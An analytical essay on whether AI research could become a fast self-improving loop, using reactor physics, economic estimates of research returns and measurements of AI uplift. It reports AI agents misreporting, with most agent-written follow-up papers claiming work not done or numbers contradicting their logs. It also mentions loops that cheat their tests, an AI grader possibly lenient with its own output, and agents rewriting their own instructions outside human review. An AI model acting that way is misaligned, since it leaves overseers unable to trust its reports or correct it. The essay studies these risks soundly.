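A nuclear reactor has both a fast and a slow feedback loop. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. When k is 1, the reaction sustains itself, and at 1.001 each generation is 0.1% larger than the last.

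At a k of 1.001, each generation of neutrons is only 0.1% larger than the last, but the generations are very short. Training slides from BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, assume that a neutron lasts 0.0001 seconds. Power would then grow 2.7-fold every tenth of a second, and a reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts after one second. The *Lecture 19 notes* from a course at BYU, an American university, use a lifetime of 0.00021 seconds, which gives a 117-fold rise in a second, still too fast for any operator to react in time.

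Real reactors are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, on average about 13 seconds after the fission, when its radioactive fragments decay. These late neutrons raise the average generation time from 0.00021 seconds to about 0.085 seconds, roughly 400 times as long. At the same k of 1.001, power now takes about 85 seconds to grow 2.7-fold. The more exact calculation at BYU gives 83 seconds, which means power rises 1.2% in one second.

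This protection lasts only while the reaction needs the late neutrons. At a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, can sustain the reaction alone. Engineers call this point prompt critical. At a k of 1.0075, power grows 2.7-fold in about a fifth of a second, so raising k by less than 1% makes the reactor respond hundreds of times as fast.

Even this change is continuous. According to *Stable Period Equation*, a page from a reactor training handbook, nothing dramatic happens to the neutrons at exactly the prompt critical point, and a reactor that comes close to it is already likely to suffer damage. Passing the point is not always disastrous, either. Operators of TRIGA research reactors do it deliberately to produce short pulses of power, according to training material from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The fuel in these reactors weakens the reaction as it heats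 up.

### Late neutrons in AI research

*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) compares a reactor's late neutrons to the delays in AI development. Training runs take months, chip factories and power stations take years to build, and people need time to approve a specification, a looser test or wider permissions for an AI system. Pesce argues that people can govern the loop only while these delays keep it slow enough for institutions to respond. Companies could remove several of these delays. A system that learned during use would not have to wait for the next training run, and a company could skip approvals to keep up with less careful rivals.

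A weak form of the fast path already exists, since an agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions and use the new version within minutes, with no training run in between. This matters mathematically because the proof by Li and colleagues that a fixed delay keeps growth from reaching infinity does not cover a loop that also has an instant channel.

In an invented example, each improvement leads to further improvements along two paths, one that takes a week and one that takes six months. As feedback moves from the slow path to the fast one, the strengths of the two paths still add up to 1.1, so the loop as a whole stays slightly above the threshold.

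| Strength of one-week path | Strength of six-month path | Time for the pace of improvement to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 137 weeks |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 51 weeks |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 18 weeks |
| 1.1 | 0 | 7 weeks |

The loop becomes almost twenty times as fast while its total strength stays the same, so an observer who tracked only strength would miss the speed-up. Most of the speed-up comes before the one-week path can sustain itself alone, so an observer who waited for that point would act only after most of it had happened.

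AI research probably has a much wider safety margin than a reactor. More than 99% of the neutrons in a reactor are prompt, so a tiny rise in k above 1 is enough for them to sustain the chain reaction on their own. If the fast path carried 30% of the feedback in AI research, total loop strength would have to exceed 3.3 before that path could sustain itself. But the fast path's share could grow, because AI developers are trying to make more kinds of improvement possible without a long training run, whereas physics fixes the share of delayed neutrons. There appears to be no published estimate of how the feedback in AI research divides between the two paths.

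Human review is a less exact match than training runs because it filters changes as well as delaying them. Burtsev counts review among the factors that determine how much of a potential gain survives development, and treats delay separately. Removing review makes the loop faster. It also makes the loop stronger if good changes were stuck in the queue, but may weaken it if reviewers were catching serious errors. Pesce argues that a loop that learns to cheat its tests stops making real progress, because later work builds on false results.

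### The nuclear pile as an argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known comparison between AI and a nuclear reactor in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). The essay retells how Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Fermi calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, the neutron multiplication factor, k, reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the experiment after 28 minutes. At a k of 0.9994, the count would have levelled off. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller piles would have expected layer 57 to make little difference.

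The story is good evidence that a steady build-up can end in a change of behaviour, but weaker evidence that the change must be sudden. The neutron count in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because of the late neutrons. With prompt neutrons alone, the same k would have doubled it in about a second or less. Even just below the threshold, at a k of 0.9994, each neutron from outside starts a chain of about 1,700 on average. By the same arithmetic, an AI loop with a strength of 0.9 would eventually turn each improvement from outside into ten.

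Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact because fission repeats the same event, while a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore does not expect AI to improve at a smooth, calculable rate. In AI research, rising capability can also change the strength of the loop itself, so growth can accelerate or stall in ways it could not in Fermi's pile. In a pile at low power, the layers and control rods set k, and the number of neutrons barely affects it.

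*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, uses the same experiment for a different argument. The pile stood under a university sports ground in the middle of a city and had few modern safety measures. It was safe because Fermi knew about delayed neutrons, could calculate the narrow margin before prompt criticality and stayed well inside it. No one can calculate such a margin for AI. This argument is stronger than the claim of a sudden jump because it requires only that AI research might have a dangerous threshold, not that it behaves like uranium.

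The pile was a separate event from the jump in the power of bombs, though people sometimes confuse the two. Grace (2015) distinguishes them in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for the research group AI Impacts. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 about 5 million times. The leap came from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength in between, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Critical mass does not explain the leap, because older explosives relied on chain reactions too.

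## Estimating what research effort buys

Fermi could calculate in advance where his pile would become self-sustaining. A similar calculation for AI research requires the return to research, λ/β, because a fully automated software loop keeps accelerating only if this ratio exceeds 1. Theory doesn't give its value, so economists estimate it from history by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

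### Research productivity in farming, medicine and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tracked research productivity over time, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and the same 2% later takes 200 researchers, research productivity has halved. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, so spending on equipment counts as additional researchers.

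"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell sharply in almost every area it examined. Research effort on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while research productivity fell by a factor of about 50. If research on pesticides and weedkillers is included, effort grew only about fivefold and productivity fell 12-fold, so the size of the decline depends heavily on what counts as corn research. Research effort on new drugs grew by 6% a year from 1970 to 2015, while the number of approved drugs per unit of effort fell by 3.5% a year. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

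For the whole US economy, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) calculate from the same data that this productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year.

A fully automated loop could sustain itself even as research productivity falls, by adding researchers fast enough to make up for the decline.

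### Reading λ/β from two growth rates

Let R be research effort, and let g_A and g_R be the growth rates of efficiency and effort. The Jones equation then implies

percentage change in g_A per year = λ · g_R − β · g_A

If growth is steady, the left side is zero and

λ/β = g_A / g_R

For the US economy, this gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1 and use a slightly different method. They get a β of 3.1, which implies a return of 0.32. Both figures are far below what a self-sustaining loop would need.

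The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change in large numbers of games. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year, so the shortcut gives a return of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 measurements gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.825. With those exponents, tests growing by 23% a year would sustain efficiency growth of 19% a year. The rest of the 55% would be temporary, and it includes a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

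Such a distortion lasts longer when λ is smaller or effort grows more slowly. Once growth is close to its steady rate, the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of about λ · g_R a year. For Stockfish that is 9% a year, so the gap takes nearly eight years to halve, and the data cover only eleven years. If research effort triples every year and λ is 0.5, the gap halves in about 15 months. The shortcut is therefore safer for AI than for chess, provided λ is not very small.

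### Weighting people and compute

Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experimental compute and inference compute into one measure of research effort by weighting the growth rate of each by its share of research spending.

The weights depend on the assumption that companies spend their money sensibly. If another dollar spent on chips bought more research than another dollar spent on salaries, a company would move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar bought the same amount of research either way. At that point, an input that takes 60% of the budget has an elasticity of 0.6, because 1% more of it costs 0.6% of the budget and so adds 0.6% to research effort.

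Suppose a company spends 40% of its research budget on people and 60% on experimental compute, and in one year doubles its staff and triples its compute. Research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.4 × 3^0.6, or about 2.55. If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year and growth is steady, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 2.55, or about 1.17. The logarithms convert yearly multiples into the continuous growth rates that the formula requires. Counting only staff would give 1.58, and counting only compute would give 1.

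Shares of spending are the wrong weights if a company cannot buy as much of an input as it wants. During a chip shortage, an extra chip is worth more than its price, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. If managers misjudge what helps research, the shares reflect their mistaken beliefs. The weights also apply only to modest changes in the mix of inputs, so they cannot be used to determine whether compute can replace people on a large scale.

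Another way to measure research effort is to subtract the rise in input prices from the growth in total research spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

### Estimates for software and AI

For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency and yearly counts of the authors who published on the subject. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, giving a 90% probability that λ/β was between about 0.03 and 37, then updated it using the growth rate for each kind of software.

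| Field | Years of efficiency data | Central estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Every central estimate is above 1 except the one for Stockfish, the best-measured case, and its standard error of 0.15 means that the true value could be slightly above 1. Only the range for logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, excludes values below 1. That estimate rests on the weakest evidence. Its growth rate comes from another paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

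Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also used evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of researchers. It found that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts λ/β above 1. But if compute grew faster than the number of researchers, as it has recently at leading laboratories, counting only people understates the growth of effort and overstates the return.

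Cunningham and colleagues include compute and estimate a return of about 1, assuming that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. They leave out the recent surge in inference compute, whose share of spending is unknown. However, their efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023, while their figures for staff and chips mostly describe the years since 2022. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the return was above 1.

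The result also depends on the estimate of efficiency growth used. Cunningham and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training, the main training run of a language model. They also cite Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who put the gain from all stages of development at 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (2026), who puts it at tenfold. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort tripled every year.

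| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho | All stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Figures for pre-training alone miss some large gains. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although such models cost more to run. A one-off gain of that size can double the yearly growth rate measured over a short period but make little difference to the rate measured over a decade.

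### Why better statistics would not be enough

AI laboratories keep much of their data on research effort private. Public staff counts do not separate researchers from other employees, and estimates of training compute have become less certain since 2024. Little is known about spending on training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge (2025) that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, estimates based on researchers and chips leave out part of the effort behind the measured gains, which went into collecting, filtering and writing data.

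Even with complete records from one company, researchers would have to decide whose effort to count, because laboratories also use ideas from one another and from universities. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Dividing the same gain in efficiency by this faster growth gives a lower estimated return.

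Long records may also contain less information than their length suggests. The US data have 67 yearly values, but research effort and productivity rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating λ from β, these values provide only about as much information as three independent ones. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate than either exponent and is enough to locate the threshold, but the speed of an acceleration depends on the difference between them. For example, a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.2 give the same return, 1.5, as 0.9 and 0.6. But in a fully automated loop, each doubling of efficiency would speed up progress by 7% with the first pair and 23% with the second.

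Efficiency is a residual, the part of the improvement in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Any error in estimating the effect of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate of efficiency. Economists have the same problem with productivity. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of productivity growth in China after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other of roughly zero, which differ largely because they use different figures for economic output. In AI, the models with the best algorithms often also have the most compute, which makes it hard to separate the two contributions. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for this could cut the estimated gain in efficiency since 2012 about tenfold.

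A more basic problem is showing that research effort caused the progress at all. Dividing the growth rates gives a positive return even if effort had no effect, because the calculation assumes that effort caused all the progress. Erdil and colleagues tested whether λ could be 0, meaning that adding researchers makes no difference. They could reject this for Stockfish but, by the usual statistical standard, not for the US economy. The more likely explanation is that the national count of researchers is a poor measure of the effort that matters, rather than that research contributes nothing to productivity. If so, the return calculated from that count is doubtful too.

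Progress can also affect research effort. After a breakthrough, investors may put more money into AI just as a run of easy discoveries begins. The extra researchers then get credit for progress that fewer people would have made anyway, and the estimate of λ is too high. If a company instead hires more people because progress has slowed, the estimate is too low. Both could happen in the same laboratory in different years.

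Economists usually deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. A lottery for work visas comes close, because it can give some laboratories more researchers than others regardless of how promising their research is. Comparing the laboratories' later progress would show what the additional people achieved. To learn λ/β rather than only λ, researchers would also have to follow the laboratories long enough to see the initial speed-up fade.

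Such cases are rare in AI. There are only a few leading laboratories, a visa lottery barely changes their total effort, and discoveries at one soon help the others. A sudden chip shortage would have a larger effect, but it would shrink training runs as well as experiments, so it would change measured progress directly. Erdil and colleagues found no convincing instrument even for Stockfish, which has unusually good public data. A laboratory could create the variation itself by randomly assigning staff and compute to teams, though this would be expensive.

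### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important algorithmic advances save a different proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones, although most estimates assume the proportion is the same. Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

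The researchers first took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but testing the improvements together gave only 7.9, because some of them overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and two further improvements brought the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

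Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that trend holds up to the size of a large 2023 training run, the Transformer's advantage there is about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also helps more in large runs, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to 3,360-fold, and the two larger changes account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

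The reconstruction relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the 350-fold figure. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale within the experiments themselves, so that finding does not depend on the extrapolation.

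A total gain of 3,360-fold over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. If research effort tripled every year, λ/β would be about 0.7. At small scale, where the total gain was less than 100-fold, the same calculation gives less than 0.4.

The progress also looks much less steady than it does in the yearly averages. If companies had been able to afford 2023-sized training runs all along, most of the gain would have come in two jumps, one when researchers introduced the Transformer and one when they corrected the balance between model size and data. Much of the smooth growth in between came from using existing methods in ever larger runs. Estimates of the return to research may therefore rest on only about two large discoveries, and the formula for λ/β requires steady growth.

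Even the rate of progress depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use an efficiency technique called mixture of experts and get more training compute every year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, even though nobody discovers anything new during the series. Compared with Transformers that lack the technique, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. An estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies both the older method and the amount of compute.

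In the software loop, better algorithms may stop helping once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms increase A, which raises capability only until A reaches T. Capability is then T², and even an unlimited supply of automated researchers could not raise it further without more compute.

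They also suggest in reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget, and no way to test methods that needed far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for ways to make better use of the compute they had, as some university laboratories already do.

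The reply is plausible, and it points to a limit of the small-scale experiments. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested improvements that became standard in modern models, so they could have missed methods that work well only in small runs. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year, which shows that progress towards a fixed and modest goal can be fast. That figure is not directly comparable with theirs, because they counted only calculations, while training time also falls when code uses the chips better. There appears to be no record of how much research effort the 700-fold gain took, so it cannot be used to estimate λ/β.

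## Measuring how much AI adds to research work

The return to research is how much progress extra effort produces. Calculating loop strength also requires an estimate of how much effort AI adds. The usual measure is uplift, which is a researcher's or team's output with AI divided by their output without it. An uplift of 2 means twice as much output.

Nobody can observe the same person doing the same month's work both with and without AI, so every method has to estimate one side of the comparison. Measuring loop strength also requires repeating the estimate with better models, because loop strength depends on how much uplift rises as models improve.

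### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks people do with AI, so the two groups of tasks should otherwise be alike. METR ran the best-known such trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the developers made these estimates before they knew whether they could use AI on the task, so the estimates could not favour either group.

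The tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to METR's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed. The developers also had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which probably left little for an assistant to add. The gap between what they believed and what was measured still matters, because many current figures for uplift are people's own estimates.

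METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more), and by 4% among the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR (2026) considers the central estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

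The main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 1.8 hours each and the other two take 12 minutes each, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

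Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because a developer could start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. Another problem was that some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed developers up. The conclusion is based on conversations with participants and the likely direction of the bias, because the trial's numbers cannot establish it.

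METR is considering several changes to its trials. It could pay developers more to take part in a shorter, more intense trial, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, although these may not resemble what people do at work. It could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would prevent developers from picking tasks to suit the rules, but even more of them might refuse to join. Any such trial also becomes more expensive as AI improves, because the extra time needed to do the same work by hand grows.

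### Surveys and why self-reports run high

Surveys are much cheaper and can reach people inside AI companies. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median reported gain was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

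Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic worked 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters to the research, the value of the week's work has barely changed. Value is the better measure of the feedback loop, but it is harder to judge.

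In separate questions, respondents to the survey estimated how long the same work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The second number should be larger, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate. The answers did not clearly show this, which suggests people cannot estimate their uplift very precisely.

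Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If they are right, the multiple rose by 54% in the first year and will rise by 25% in the next. The strength of a feedback loop depends on changes like these, but respondents gave the first figure from memory and guessed the last.

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimates had reached as much as 12-fold by October, and that METR considers these estimates very weak evidence.

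The higher figures may be partly real, since Anthropic's researchers have early access to strong models and a lot of practice with them. But people asked about uplift have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged this by about 40 percentage points. METR also suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count all the tasks they do now, including many they would never have started without AI. In March, Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking about projects people would have worked on anyway.

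Survey results also depend on who responds. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

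A similar gap appears in the wider economy. Fortune (2026) describes a survey by the Atlanta Fed, a branch of the US central bank, in which about 750 executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Fed attributed the difference to delays before better work shows up as output, so the executives didn't necessarily overestimate the gains.

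METR recommends that AI companies prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the individual staff who use the tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but nobody had to pay. To get more honest answers, METR suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some participants for a month and pay them the compensation they had asked for.

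### What activity records show

Company records don't rely on people's memories, but they mostly count activity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company does not reward people for how many lines they write, but it still calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Counting it as four years of saved labour would exaggerate its value, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

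Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Automatic judgements can be too generous. In a different setting, METR's *Notes* summarise a finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a well-known benchmark.

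Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, a model five months older, 51% of the time.

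Anthropic picked these moments because the human had chosen poorly, which favours the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have overtaken researchers.

OpenAI published records of its own AI use in September 2026. Until June, its agents' total running time was less than its research staff's working time. By mid-August, the agents' running time had reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the tenth who used it most were using more than $7,000 worth.

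An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that solves the problem, so the ratio does not mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs.

OpenAI also tracked how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Estimates of the time agents save have to subtract the time people spend steering them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the reported success rates could be too high or too low.

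Other OpenAI records show where agents help. Researchers ask fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and several teams that held advice sessions for researchers saw attendance fall in 2026. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what agents write. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, even though OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month. But the company had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, so agents account for only part of the increase.

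METR (2026) estimated the time saved by AI agents by having an AI judge read transcripts of their work and estimate how long a person would have needed to do it. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of human estimates, but METR checked only 34 samples. It applied the method to 5,305 transcripts from its own staff and treats the results as an upper bound on the productivity gain. One reason to do so is that the method cannot identify which tasks people would have skipped without AI.

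### Letting experts grade an agent's research

Surveys and logs mostly cover AI as an assistant. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI could replace a researcher for a whole project, using "shadow evaluations". An agent received the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, so it could not find the answer online or have seen it in training. The researchers who wrote the paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

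The main tests ran Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each run lasted six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional credit for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the agent's papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

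The agent handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But it abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona run, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agent also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and it mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning its experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

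Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, in case their general-purpose software had held Claude back. This agent had the opposite budget problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same ways as Claude.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model, but the team could not test the stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

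AI agents do far better when a research problem comes with a score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the strong model's results under weak supervision and its results when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

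How much AI adds to research therefore depends largely on how much of the work can be scored in this way. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, with rare breakthroughs in between. If so, agents could speed up most of the work without being able to write an original paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much frontier progress depends on the open-ended research they tested.

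A newer and larger test also found that agents fall short on open-ended projects. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state what a good one must contain. Nine agents wrote a follow-up to each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its logs.

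This result applies less directly to AI research, because most of the papers were in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The standard was also strict, since missing one condition was enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine agents, also did the grading. It passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, more than any other agent, and may have been lenient with its own work. Still, a false claim in a finished paper reduces uplift even if the rest is good, because a person has to check everything.

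Neither study estimates uplift. An agent that cannot finish a project alone may still double the output of a researcher who steers it.

### From faster coding to faster research

Research includes reading, planning, discussion and interpreting results as well as coding. If s is the share of working time that coding took before AI, and coding becomes g times as fast, then the same work as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

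1 / (1 − s + s/g)

Suppose coding takes half the time on a project and becomes 8 times as fast. A project that took 100 hours now takes 56.25, with 6.25 for coding and 50 for everything else, so the work is 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 hours would remain, and the work would be only twice as fast.

| Coding's original share of the work | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
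|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.33 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.71 | 10 |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

In the first row, coding takes only 11% of the remaining time, so making it another 1% faster speeds up the whole job by 0.11%. Speeding up the rest of the work helps much more. If AI made coding 8 times as fast and everything else only 1.3 times as fast, the whole job would be 2.24 times as fast, which is more than infinitely fast coding could achieve alone.

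The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when AI makes code quicker to write, a researcher may use more of it to save time on other tasks, for instance by running ten quick tests instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. The gain could then exceed the limit in the table.

### Kwa's estimate for Anthropic

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allows for such changes and starts from Anthropic's report that code output per person rose eightfold. People who produce eight times as much code are not necessarily coding eight times as fast, because the share of their time they spend coding may also have changed. If research required a fixed amount of code for every hour of other work, and coding had been half of the work, useful code output could not even have doubled. An eightfold rise therefore means that either extra code can partly replace other work or much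 of the extra code is useless.

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI has not sped up anything else, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. σ again measures how easily one kind of work can substitute for another, with values above 1 meaning that it can do so easily. If σ is 1, researchers keep spending half their time on coding, and 1% more code raises research output by 0.5%. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

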